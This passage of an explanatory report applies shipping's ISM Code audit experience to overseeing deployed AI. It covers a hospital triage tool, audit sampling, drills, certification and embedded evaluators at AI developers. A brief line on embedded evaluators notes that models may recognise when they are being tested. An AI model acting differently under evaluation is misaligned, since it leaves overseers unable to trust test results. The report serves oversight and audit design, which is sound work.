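Suppose an update makes the triage tool rank 15 per cent of patients as urgent when the right figure is still 20 per cent. A nurse who sees 20 patients in a shift would get about three urgent rankings instead of the expected four, which also happens on many ordinary days. Across 2,000 patients, the logs would show about 300 urgent rankings instead of 400, a drop that chance alone would almost never produce.

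The hospital should therefore have software search the logs for warning signs. It could list every patient the tool ranked low who entered intensive care within 24 hours, and every case where a nurse overruled the tool. It could also compare rankings before and after each update, and between groups of patients. A clinician then has to check the cases, since some patients get worse for reasons nobody could have foreseen at triage.

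This method misses errors too. A patient who gave up waiting and went to another hospital may leave no sign in the logs, and a nurse will overrule the AI only if they notice something. The random samples of ordinary cases recommended earlier are still needed.

### Estimating what everyone missed

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake, and the researchers who compared flag States' accident records used versions of it.

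Suppose staff report 40 incidents in three months. A separate check of the logs for the same period finds 50, and 10 incidents appear on both lists. Staff thus reported 10 of the 50 incidents in the logs, or a fifth. If they also reported a fifth of all incidents, their 40 reports imply a total of 200:

40 × 50 / 10 = 200

The hospital knows of 80 different incidents, because 40 plus 50 counts the shared 10 twice. The other 120 are on neither list.

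The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that staff are as likely to report an incident that the log check finds as one it misses. This is rarely quite true. Both methods tend to catch obvious failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If there were another 100 incidents too subtle for either method to find, the true total would be 300, but the estimate would still be 200.

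The estimate can also be too high if nurses mainly report frozen screens while the log check mainly finds wrong rankings, because fewer incidents then appear in both sources. With only four shared incidents, the formula would give 500. The hospital can reduce this problem by making a separate estimate for each kind of incident, provided it has enough cases of each.

Chance also affects the estimate because the overlap is small. Even if the lists were independent and the true total were 200, the overlap could easily be 7 or 13, giving estimates of about 286 or 154. Matching errors have a similar effect, so someone should remove false alarms and then compare the two lists by patient and time. Whoever checks the logs should not see the staff reports beforehand, since the reports would influence where that person looks.

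The hospital should treat 200 as a rough figure, but it is far more informative than 40, which managers might otherwise take for the total.

### When more reports are good news

Suppose that in the next three months staff report 60 incidents, the log check finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is now 60 × 40 / 20 = 120. Incidents have probably fallen, but reports have risen by half because staff now report half of all incidents instead of a fifth.

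A rise in reports can also mean that the tool has become worse, for example if most of the new reports arrived just after an update or if more of them involve serious harm. If the hospital has just introduced a reporting quota, the rise may not reflect any change in the tool. Managers therefore need to read the reports and compare them with the logs before they react to the rise.

Reacting too soon to near-miss reports can do lasting damage. Yogendra Bhattacharya cites research by van der Schaaf on an industrial site where senior managers announced that a high number of near-miss reports meant poor safety. Reports then fell, though the number of near misses probably stayed the same.

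## Auditing from the inside

An organisation can use internal audits to find weaknesses before they hurt anyone, whereas incident reports and logs record what has already gone wrong. The ISM Code requires shipping companies to audit themselves, but many people who see the results think poorly of the audits, partly because auditors spend more time reading documents than watching people work. An organisation that deploys AI can do better if its auditors check random cases, watch staff use the system, and switch it off without warning to see what happens.

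### What section 12 requires

IACS (2020), the international association of classification societies, defines an ISM audit as a systematic and independent check based on objective evidence. The auditor must establish whether the SMS meets the Code's requirements and whether the company carries it out effectively. A company can pass the first test and fail the second by writing a good procedure that nobody uses.

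Section 12 of the Code, which the training site EduMaritime reproduces, requires companies to do this checking themselves through the yearly internal audits described earlier. Companies must also periodically evaluate whether the SMS as a whole is effective. They must pass the results to everyone responsible for the area concerned, and the managers in charge must correct deficiencies promptly.

Many organisations call the periodic evaluation a management review. In an audit, an auditor checks whether the crew follow the procedure for entering an enclosed tank. In a management review, managers decide whether that procedure is good enough and whether the crew have the time and equipment to follow it. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Safety Management Manual* (2010), written for its research ships, separates the two tasks. Trained employees with no conflict of interest carry out the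 yearly audit. The master reviews past audits and non-conformities, judges how well the SMS is working, and sends recommendations to the director of ship operations.

The Code sets no minimum length for an internal audit and does not require the auditor to watch anyone work.

### Spotless reports on bad ships

Most of the groups that IMO's 2024 panel interviewed said internal audits were poor. Some auditors never went on board, and one interviewee called remote internal audits "complete garbage". A port State control official said the internal audit report is sometimes missing and sometimes "all perfect", even though the inspectors walking around the ship are ready to detain it.

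Port officers mostly board ships that look risky, so they probably see a disproportionate number of bad audits. But certifying bodies had similar complaints. One said that some companies did not carry out internal audits correctly. Another described company representatives who knew about problems but did not raise them internally and waited for the outside auditor to do it, apparently because they found that easier.

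Outside auditors often find fault with this part of the SMS. Between 2019 and 2023, 13.1 per cent of the non-conformities that recognized organizations found in companies concerned the reporting and analysis of incidents, and 13.3 per cent concerned the company's own verification and review, a total of 26.4 per cent. The combined share was 22.5 per cent in the data from one flag State that does its own audits. These figures are a poor measure of audit quality, because a company can receive a non-conformity for holding its internal audit late.

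Some companies also give their crews a reason to hide problems from auditors. According to one recognized organization, these companies set a target of zero non-conformities, so the master fights every finding. Sixteen of the 273 seafarers who wrote answers for the panel described audits and inspections as an extra burden. They mentioned pressure to know the SMS by heart and the risk of blame if an auditor found something.

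### Why auditors check documents

Batalden and Sydnes (2015) offer the best explanation of how audits stop reflecting the work. They studied offshore support vessels, which carry supplies to oil platforms and do other work around them, and their interviews showed that auditors mainly inspect documents. According to the IMO panel's summary, some auditors did not know enough about the ships' operations to assess them properly. Auditors without this knowledge can still check paperwork, such as whether someone signed the risk assessment for unloading cargo beside a platform.

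Auditors also usually came while the ship was at berth, which was convenient for everyone but meant they couldn't see how the crew kept the ship in position in a heavy swell or handed over the watch at four in the morning. Auditors therefore knew about the most dangerous parts of the job only from paperwork.

Companies soon learn what auditors look at. If an auditor always asks for the signed risk assessment and never watches the job, a company can improve its audit result by improving the form, but not by unloading more safely. Some companies therefore shape their SMS to suit the audit. Batalden and Sydnes's interviews covered one part of the industry, so they are better evidence of how this happens than of how often it does. Internal auditors can also come to rely on documents, as one of Bhattacharya's tanker company managers did.

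Storkersen, whose thesis on Norwegian coastal shipping draws on fieldwork and 83 interviews, describes a similar but wider change. Inspectors used to judge the quality of what they saw, whereas auditors now check whether a system exists and whether people use it. Balakrishnan points out in *Crimes of Obedience* (2024) that the Code is full of words open to interpretation, so two conscientious auditors can reach different conclusions about the same ship.

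Herdzik (2026), in *Remarks on the Evaluation of the Correct Implementation of the ISM Code*, writes that companies invent training and create a flow of messages between ship and office to satisfy an audit. He considers this fairly common and hard to detect. He also describes shore departments that press engineers to complete maintenance reports on time, sometimes knowing that nobody did the inspection. Herdzik relies on his own observations and on conversations with ships' engineers, so his account is good evidence that these practices occur but can't show how widespread they are. Sharma, in *Development Of Model for Measuring Audit Quality in Maritime Safety Management*, notes that there is little research on the quality of ISM audits.

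### What audits correct

Other industries have this problem too. Bjelle and Sydnes, who examined audits of emergency response in Norwegian industry, cite researchers in several sectors who doubt whether auditors find evidence of what people actually do. Among them, Blewett and O'Keefe (2011) criticised audits that produce paperwork for its own sake, auditors who lacked competence or independence, and the practice of giving each site a score. Managers whose rewards depend on the score have a reason to argue about it and ignore the problem behind it.

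Ben Hutchinson, who studied safety audits with Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae, found that audits were not effective at detecting the weak signals that come before a disaster. Bateman, of the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, reports that Hutchinson concluded audits worked more as a source of comfort than as a way to find and fix serious problems. The Dali's flushing pump was one such weak signal. Synergy's inspectors photographed it, but nobody asked why it was running.

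This finding suggests that a long list of corrections may not mean the work is safe. An auditor who reports 30 missing signatures looks thorough, and managers who then obtain them look responsive, but neither has learned whether the signed work was safe. The IMO panel likewise cites studies in which companies used "quick fixes" to close non-conformities, and the people it interviewed said that certifying bodies sometimes accepted poor evidence that a company had corrected a problem.

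Auditors from inside the company may also fail to recognise a breach of the SMS as a finding if they have accepted it for years. In 12 of the 65 accident reports the panel examined, the company as a whole was not following its own SMS. The panel gives the example of an SMS that requires a lookout on the bridge day and night, while everyone, including the managers ashore, accepts that there isn't one.

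### Who should audit

An AI oversight lead who designed the safety system should not audit it. The lead will tend to check whether nurses follow the procedures and forget to ask whether the procedures make sense. The lead can explain the system and supply documents, but someone else should choose the cases and write the report.

The hospital group with four emergency departments could use its own clinicians for much of the auditing. A nurse from the first department could audit the second, a nurse from the second could audit the third, and so on, with a nurse from the fourth auditing the first. No department would audit the one that audits it, which removes one temptation to be lenient. These nurses would recognise a shortcut at once, and they could visit at night more easily than an auditor from a distant office. They would need training in auditing and paid time to do it.

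Nurses are in a weak position to audit the lead or the accountable executive. The group's internal audit team should examine those two, with help from an independent data specialist, and report directly to the board. A deployer without such a team could exchange auditors with another organisation or hire an auditor for a few days, but a hired auditor who wants the work again next year may prefer to please the client.

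### The order of the audit

The order below is an inference from the weaknesses in shipping audits, and no study has tested it on AI.

1. List every AI system in use, including those nobody approved.
2. Choose cases at random.
3. Watch people do the work.
4. Compare written records with the systems' logs.
5. Run an unannounced drill in which the AI fails or staff must switch it off.
6. Check that earlier corrections worked.
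7. Take the decisions that follow to management.

The list comes first because an auditor can't check a system nobody has mentioned. The hospital's approved list might contain the triage tool and the software that drafts letters. The auditor should also check invoices, the websites that staff computers connect to, and AI features that suppliers have added to older programs. Then the auditor should ask staff what they use, and promise that an honest answer won't get them into trouble. A doctor may admit to pasting patients' notes into a public chatbot because the approved software is too slow. The hospital needs to stop the practice, but it also needs to know about the slow software, or the doctor will find another chatbot.

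Some systems on the list may be AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, such as booking follow-up appointments. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing agents in a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors. Under these principles, an agent should have only the access it needs, and people should be able to trace its actions back to it. The auditor's list should therefore record what each agent is allowed to do and whose name it acts under.

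### How many cases to check

Auditors often look at a handful of cases, and a handful will usually miss an occasional fault. Suppose the hospital requires a nurse to measure each patient's blood pressure before accepting the tool's ranking, and that nurses skip this in a share *p* of cases. The chance that one random case is in order is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* cases are in order is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of finding at least one breach is:

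1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For this to be at least 95 per cent, the number of cases must be:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If nurses skip the measurement in 5 per cent of cases, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 cases.

| Share of cases that break the procedure | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding one by checking only 10 cases |
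|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 65% |
| 5% | 59 | 40% |
| 2% | 149 | 18% |
| 1% | 299 | 10% |

If each case takes ten minutes, checking 59 takes nearly ten hours and checking 299 takes nearly 50. The hospital should base the number on how much harm a breach could do. Looking for a rare breach that could kill someone may justify a week of an auditor's time, but looking for a missing initial doesn't.

If an auditor finds no breach in 59 cases, a breach rate of 5 per cent or more is unlikely, but nurses may still not always follow the procedure. A breach rate of 2 per cent would produce a clean sample of this size about three times in ten.

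The calculation works only if the cases are random. A manager who picks them will pick tidy ones, even without meaning to. The auditor should draw them from the list of everyone who arrived at the department, because the tool's log leaves out patients whom staff ranked without it.

The sample must also cover every shift. Suppose a fifth of patients arrive at night, and night nurses skip the measurement for a quarter of them, while day nurses never skip it. Overall, nurses skip the measurement for 5 per cent of patients, but an auditor who samples only the day shift will find no breaches, however many cases they check. If the auditor suspects the night shift and samples it separately, 11 random cases are enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding a breach.

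### Watching the work and comparing records

A case file can't show why a nurse skipped a measurement, but an auditor who watches the department for half an hour might see that three nurses share one working blood pressure monitor. People take more care when somebody is watching, so the auditor should also compare the visit with the logs of other shifts. If nurses spent 40 seconds on each ranking during the visit but typically spend nine, the auditor has not seen how they normally work.

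Logs can also contradict written records. Suppose a department has signed forms recording that staff switched off the tool on each of the last 12 Mondays to test the manual method. If the tool's log shows no interruption on any of those days, the tests did not happen as recorded. The log might also show that nurses overruled the tool 40 times in a month, while the department's records give a reason for only six. The auditor should ask about the other 34 before deciding what went wrong, because the nurses may have had nowhere to write a reason.

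### The unannounced drill

Several groups told the IMO panel that a drill is a good indication of whether a crew understand the emergency procedures and can apply them. Yet the Code doesn't require outside auditors to see one. A recognized organization added that an auditor who does watch a drill may learn little from it, because there is so little time. The panel recommended that auditors observe drills when they verify ships. An internal auditor has more time, and can come back on another day if the first drill goes badly.

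*From Compliance to Foresight* (Ramidi, 2026), an opinion article for ship managers, argues that the more companies prove their compliance, the more they risk missing how a ship will behave under stress. A drill can reveal some of this, especially if nobody has rehearsed it, because staff who know when a drill is coming will have the paper forms ready.

The hospital must not endanger patients to test its staff. The accountable executive should approve the drill in advance, and a senior clinician with the power to stop it should be present. The tool should keep running on a screen that only this clinician can see, so that they can step in if the nurses and the tool disagree about a patient who looks very ill. An extra nurse should be on hand, and the hospital should postpone the drill if the waiting room is full.

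In the simplest drill, the screens go blank and the auditor records when staff respond. If the tool stops at 2.15 a.m., a nurse ranks the first patient by hand at 2.21, and nobody tells the AI oversight lead until 3.05, the department has a workable manual method but a poor way of raising the alarm.

It is harder to test whether staff notice an AI that keeps running but gives bad answers. The auditor should never feed false rankings to nurses treating real patients. Nurses could work through 20 invented patients on a training screen, without knowing that the tool will start ranking chest pain as minor after the eighth. The auditor can see how many more patients pass before someone questions the rankings, and whether that person feels able to switch off the tool. Nurses on a training screen will be more alert than nurses at the end of a night shift, so a good result is weaker evidence than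 a bad one.

An auditor should test whether staff can switch an agent off and whether they can deal with the work it leaves unfinished. Bengio and colleagues include the ability to interrupt an agent among their ten principles. If staff stop the booking agent halfway through its work, some patients may have lost their old appointment and not yet received a new one. The auditor should check that someone can find those patients the same day.

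### Checking that corrections worked

When an auditor reports a problem, the quickest response is to correct the case the auditor found. Suppose an audit finds that nine of 59 patients had no blood pressure reading. Emailing the nurses a reminder would be enough to mark the finding as closed. Buying two more monitors might solve the problem, but only a later check of the work can show whether it did.

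The auditor should close a finding only on evidence of work done after the correction, not on a new procedure or a training record. Two or three months later, the auditor can draw a fresh random sample of that work, and the person who made the correction should have no part in choosing it.

The hospital should also count the problems that return. Suppose an audit produced 20 findings and managers reported closing 18 of them, or 90 per cent. If the next audit finds six of those 18 again, managers solved only 12 of the 20, or 60 per cent. A repeated finding usually deserves more attention than a new one, because the first remedy failed and somebody believed it had worked.

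### Taking decisions to management

Managers find it harder to do nothing when an auditor brings them choices than when they receive only a list of findings. For the missing readings, the accountable executive might have to choose whether to buy more monitors by March, stop using the tool at night, or accept the risk in writing and explain why. Each decision needs a named person, a date and the money to carry it out.

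The management review should look at the audit together with incident reports, drill results and the lead's unanswered objections. A problem that seems minor in one of these may turn up in all of them. Managers should also consider whether to keep each AI system, since a tool they approved two years ago may now run on a different model and be used for something else.

Staff should hear what managers decided about an audit's findings. Christensen (2013), a thesis on ships serving Norway's offshore oil industry, treats the crew's involvement and sense of ownership as a precondition for a successful safety management system. Nurses who get new monitors after an audit will probably speak more freely to the next auditor. Nobody's bonus should depend on the number of findings, or departments will learn to fight findings, as some ships' masters do.

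### What AI tools can do in an audit

AI can take over some of the tedious work of auditing. A person might check 59 cases in ten hours, but software can check every case in the logs. It can pick out 40 forms that someone signed within two minutes, comments copied from one month to the next, or a nurse who apparently approved rankings while on holiday. It can also compare a long manual with what the logs show people doing, and list the differences for the auditor to examine.

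An AI tool used for auditing can't find what nobody recorded, such as a warning about the audited system that nurses shout across the room but never write down. It also can't easily tell when a nurse is afraid to answer a question in front of her manager. It may misread a record or report a problem that doesn't exist, so a person should check the original record before accusing anyone.

The auditor also needs to check cases the software doesn't flag. Suppose the software searches 20,000 cases and flags 300. If the auditor checks 59 of the remaining 19,700 at random and finds nothing wrong, up to 5 per cent of the 19,700 could still plausibly contain a breach. That is 985 cases, more than three times as many as the software flagged. Checking 299 at random and finding nothing wrong would lower the plausible maximum to about 197.

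Bengio and colleagues warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that people may struggle to understand and verify the result. A hospital faces a smaller version of this problem if it audits the triage tool with software from the tool's provider. The two may share the same model and mistakes. The hospital should use a different system for the audit where it can, test that system on cases with known faults, and add it to the list of AI systems that the next auditor will check.

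## Certifying and inspecting from the outside

A patient or an insurer has little reason to rely on a hospital's audit of itself. Shipping adds two outside checks, certification and port State control. The certifying auditors' work varies widely, and the companies they audit usually pay them. Port officers don't depend on the company for their pay, but they have only hours on board. An organisation that deploys AI has no port officer to catch what its outside auditor missed, so it needs to take more care than a shipping company in choosing the auditor and deciding what the auditor may see.

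### How a company gets its certificates

A new company can't show that its safety system works before it has run any ships, so the ISM Code lets it start with interim certificates. An interim Document of Compliance lasts up to 12 months. To get one, the company must have an SMS that meets the Code's objectives and a plan for meeting the full requirements within that time. A ship's interim Safety Management Certificate lasts up to six months, and the flag State can extend it by another six in special cases.

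For the full certificates, auditors examine the office and then each ship. IMO's guidelines expect the SMS to have been running for at least three months ashore and on at least one ship of each type the company operates. The Document of Compliance lists those types, so a company certified for bulk carriers needs a further audit before it can run tankers. Auditors return to the office every year and to each ship at least once during the five years, normally between the second and third anniversaries. Renewing either certificate requires a new audit.

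The flag State is responsible for all this, but the company usually pays. Most flag States authorise several recognized organizations, and the company hires one of them. Owners were paying classification societies to survey their ships long before the Code existed, and few governments could replace them. An official from a large flag State told IMO's 2024 panel that a government office could never follow up so many ships by itself.

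The arrangement gives auditors a reason to go easy on their customers. Nearly all the groups the panel interviewed agreed that recognized organizations risked a conflict of interest, though a few had not experienced one. A port State control official pointed out that a classification society may have helped a company develop its SMS, and would then find it awkward to call that SMS bad. A company representative thought auditors held back findings for fear of losing the company's business. According to Herdzik, some owners did try to move to "friendly" societies. The formation of IACS, whose members agreed on common standards, only partly stopped them.

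Competition also keeps audits short. One recognized organization told the panel that it couldn't lengthen its audits alone, because rivals would take advantage.

Some of the complaints go too far. Five recognized organizations reported 150 major non-conformities in companies and 1,499 on ships between 2019 and 2023, although one flag State official had "yet to see" a recognized organization raise one. Major non-conformities were about 3 per cent of the five organizations' findings in companies and 6 per cent of those on ships.

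The panel favoured using one organization for ISM audits and another for a ship's other surveys. A flag State that had allowed this for 20 years called it effective. This separation should make auditors less reluctant to criticise a system that their own colleagues helped to write, but the company would still pay both organizations.

### Could auditors have found the faults?

Two analysts on the IMO study read 65 accident reports and asked whether anyone could have found the fault in the safety system beforehand. They answered yes for 37 accidents and "maybe" or "probably" for another 13, together 77 per cent of the total.

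The analysts knew how each case ended, which probably made the faults look easier to find than they were. Someone who knows that a fire started in a particular store room will notice earlier signs of trouble there. An auditor who boards a month before the fire sees hundreds of rooms, records and people, and doesn't know which ones matter. The panel used two analysts to reduce personal bias, but hindsight could have misled both in the same way.

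A fairer test would give experienced auditors the earlier records of 65 ships that had accidents and 65 similar ships that did not, without telling them which were which. If the auditors found serious faults equally often in both groups, the faults would be of little use in predicting accidents. Until somebody runs this test, the 77 per cent suggests that many faults were visible, but it does not show what share of accidents better audits would have prevented.

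Differences between the recognized organizations provide separate evidence. Five of them told the panel how many audits they carried out from 2019 to 2023 and how many produced at least one non-conformity.

| Recognized organization | Company audits | Share with findings | Ship audits | Share with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,980 | 9.1% | 18,800 | 9.2% |
| B | 895 | 50.1% | 7,715 | 45.8% |
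| C | 3,585 | 19.2% | 14,641 | 22.5% |
| D | 2,617 | 21.4% | 8,090 | 20.3% |
| F | 5,063 | 26.1% | 21,696 | 24.2% |

Organization A had findings in 1,728 of its ship audits. At organization B's rate, it would have had them in about 8,600. If the two audited identical fleets, A would find about a fifth as many cases as B.

But their fleets may well differ. B's customers might own older ships or types that need more maintenance. B might also be too strict. Flag States give auditors different instructions, ranging from very detailed to almost none, according to one organization. The auditors may also use different labels. The panel left out "observations", a milder kind of finding, so an auditor who records a worn rope as an observation will look more lenient than one who calls the same rope a non-conformity.

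Port inspections could help settle this, because port officers should also find less wrong with A's ships if they really were in much better order. The panel couldn't make this comparison because most of its audit data lacked the ships' identification numbers. The table gives good reason to suspect that the choice of auditor affects the result, but it doesn't show by how much.

### Why certification is still worth having

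Half of the groups the panel interviewed called ISM certification effective and said audits were generally useful. Before the Code, outsiders inspected ships but rarely audited the managers who set the ships' budgets. One recognized organization said the Code's main benefit was that "finally someone visits and audits the managers".

The auditors also find many non-conformities. Organizations A to E recorded 30,818 over the five years, and companies had to respond to each one. Some responses were superficial, but others very likely made ships safer.

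Flag State representatives told the panel that their fleets' performance had got worse after they delegated certification. This is evidence against delegating certification without supervising it, but not against certification itself. Supervision ranged from yearly visits to "nothing at all", as one recognized organization put it. Flag States that do supervise their auditors said they check them in person, watch for trends in their results, and suspend poor performers.

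### Port officers as a second check

Port State control is useful because the company doesn't choose the inspector. In the Asia-Pacific region, 27,544 ships called at ports in 2023, and officers inspected 18,298 of them, about two thirds. Of the ships they detained from 2013 to 2023, 4,247 (39.4 per cent) had ISM deficiencies.

Officers recorded ISM deficiencies in 2,329 inspections in 2013 but in only 1,190 in 2023, although they carried out more than 30,000 inspections in each year. The share of ships with these deficiencies that they detained rose from 24.8 to 37.6 per cent, even though the number detained fell from about 580 to 450. The share rose because the milder cases, which didn't lead to detention, fell by more than half, while detentions fell by less than a quarter.

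One possible reason is that companies fixed their smaller problems. Another is that officers changed what they wrote down. In 2013 they recorded 3,100 ISM deficiencies in those 2,329 inspections, or about four for every three inspections. In 2023 they recorded 1,190 deficiencies in 1,190 such inspections, or exactly one per inspection, which looks more like a change in how officers filled in the form than a change in the ships. The figures are therefore weak evidence that safety management improved.

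Port officers also have little time. One told the panel that a ship may be due to sail in six hours, so officers often look at records without checking that anyone did the work. Inspectors who were once engineers tend to look at different things from those who were captains. One company representative said that inspectors in some countries use inspections to extract bribes.

Officers have particular trouble checking that a company has corrected its SMS. If they detain a ship because the lifeboat engine won't start, they can go back and watch it start, but if the problem is safety management, they receive written statements that outside auditors have been on board. One official described accepting these as "an act of trust". The officers then depend on the auditors whose work the inspection was supposed to check.

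Lee (2016), in *A study on the effectiveness of the ISM Code*, tested how ISM audits and port inspections affect each other. The dissertation followed some ships from an audit to their next port inspection, and others from a port inspection to their next audit, over intervals of 180 and 365 days. Lee reasoned that if the Code works, each check should improve the result of the next.

Audits were followed by improvements across the whole safety system, but only over the longer interval. Port inspections had a quicker effect, limited to areas such as maintenance and documents, where audits were weaker. Lee concluded that audits and inspections complement each other and that the Code was "partially working". Lee also wanted auditors to check more carefully whether companies had corrected the faults port officers found.

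This pattern makes sense, because a crew can replace a fire hose before the ship sails, but retraining takes longer. Port inspections may not have caused all of the quick improvement that follows them, though. Officers tend to pick ships that look risky, and a ship inspected at its worst will often look better next time even if nobody has done anything.

### Why oil companies send their own inspectors

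An oil company that hires a badly run tanker may lose its cargo, its reputation and a lot of money if there is a spill. A certificate from an auditor paid by the tanker's operator gives it little protection. Since 1993 oil companies have shared tanker inspection reports through their industry forum, so that many companies can use the same inspection. In 2004 the forum added a standard for the managers ashore, Tanker Management and Self Assessment.

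Distrust of ISM certificates probably explains why shared inspections continued, but it can't be the whole reason for them, because they began before the Code was mandatory. One company's representative told the IMO panel that its ships and offices had passed flag State audits with no findings, and that a port officer or oil company had found 20 faults within weeks.

The customer who would suffer from a bad ship arranges these inspections, which gives the inspector a better reason to inspect carefully. This incentive doesn't guarantee a good result, as the Torepo's grounding showed.

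### Certificates for AI management

Organisations that adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary standard for managing AI, are certified in much the same way as shipping companies. They choose and pay a certification body, whose auditors first review the documents and then check whether people follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

National accreditation bodies can check the certifiers, much as a flag State should check a recognized organization. Since July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what certifiers of AI management systems must be able to do. A buyer should check that a certificate comes from an accredited body, because the standard doesn't prevent unaccredited bodies from selling certificates.

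Technology suppliers were among the first to announce certificates, including Amazon Web Services in late 2024 and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in January 2025. Much less is publicly known about how well the audits work. Certifiers do not generally publish how often they find non-conformities or refuse a certificate, so outsiders cannot compare them the way IMO's panel compared recognized organizations. There is also no good evidence yet on whether certified organisations have fewer AI incidents.

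A certificate covers a management system within limits the organisation proposes, and doesn't certify any one product. A firm could hold a valid certificate for the department that builds its billing software while a different department builds its triage tool. A hospital that sees the certificate on the firm's website should ask for the scope statement before relying on the certificate.

### New York City's hiring audits

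New York City has tried making outside audits compulsory for organisations that use AI. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours people of each sex and ethnic group. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

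For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit.

The researchers could not say how many of the rest were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An applicant who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it.

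A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department that enforces the law relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When auditors tested the city's helpline, operators failed to pass on three quarters of the calls correctly. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

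This comparison is more informative than the one between recognized organizations A and B, because both reviewers examined the same companies. Although the 17 were only potential breaches, and some might have been lawful, the department had clearly not looked hard enough.

Even if strictly enforced, the law would require an employer to publish the audit result but not to act on it, so a company could lawfully keep using a tool that its own audit shows to be biased. Port State control has other faults, but it has the three things a rule for deployers needs: a clear test of who is covered, an inspector who checks without waiting for complaints, and a consequence for a bad result.

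### Evaluators inside the AI developers

In late 2026 two leading AI developers began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. The evaluators study how the firms build and test their models rather than auditing organisations that use AI. Deployers can still learn from the terms of this access what an outsider can obtain from a powerful company that has agreed to a check.

Until recently, outside evaluators worked under tight restrictions. When the non-profit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the results.

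Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses too much. A model still in development can do damage inside the company. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wanted to become an embedded evaluator and so had an interest in the conclusion. But the argument is sound for the same reason as the complaint about auditors who visit ships only in port.

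Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work there. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research published its own details in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

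| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with ongoing access pledged | Six people for four months | On site for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within agreed rules | OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception |
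| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Public reports, including on the limits of the work | Findings for both OpenAI and the public |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories | OpenAI can cut confidential information and ask for a delay | Same as for Apollo Research |

Anthropic's categories for redaction include customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a clever safeguard, because the company can keep a real secret but risks public criticism if it hides something merely embarrassing.

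OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the pilot fell short of that promise. Apollo Research has the right to explain the limits of its access, which partly makes up for this because readers can learn what its team could not check.

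Payment creates less of a conflict of interest at Anthropic than in ship certification. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), reports that Anthropic does not pay METR for its oversight work. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, and gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies.

An evaluator can have ties to a company that doesn't pay it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The essay quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

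Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the lack of a veto in them answers part of the criticism. The point about authority still stands, because a port officer can detain a ship against its owner's wishes, while METR can only publish its findings and rely on others to act.

The reports will be useful to a hospital mainly if its supplier builds on one of these companies' models. Even then, the reports can't show whether the triage tool works on the hospital's patients or whether nurses can switch it off.

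### A proposal for proper AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a full system of outside audits for the leading developers, with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and this was about the best that anyone had achieved by January 2026. The next level, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires auditors to see more private information and examine the whole organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

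Several of the paper's proposals address faults that shipping knows well. Standard terms for every audit would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and wait before joining a company they had audited or auditing a company they had worked for. A public body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit, a problem for which it has no settled answer.

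Their most useful idea for a deployer is that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when an important one changes. If a bank's auditor approved a loan model in March and the supplier retrained it in May, the finding would lapse in May, regardless of the date on the certificate.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and these organisations would gain work from such a system. The system is also untested. Shipping's experience suggests that the body overseeing the auditors will need the most attention, because flag States have had the power to oversee auditors for decades and some have barely used it.

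### What a deployer can arrange for itself

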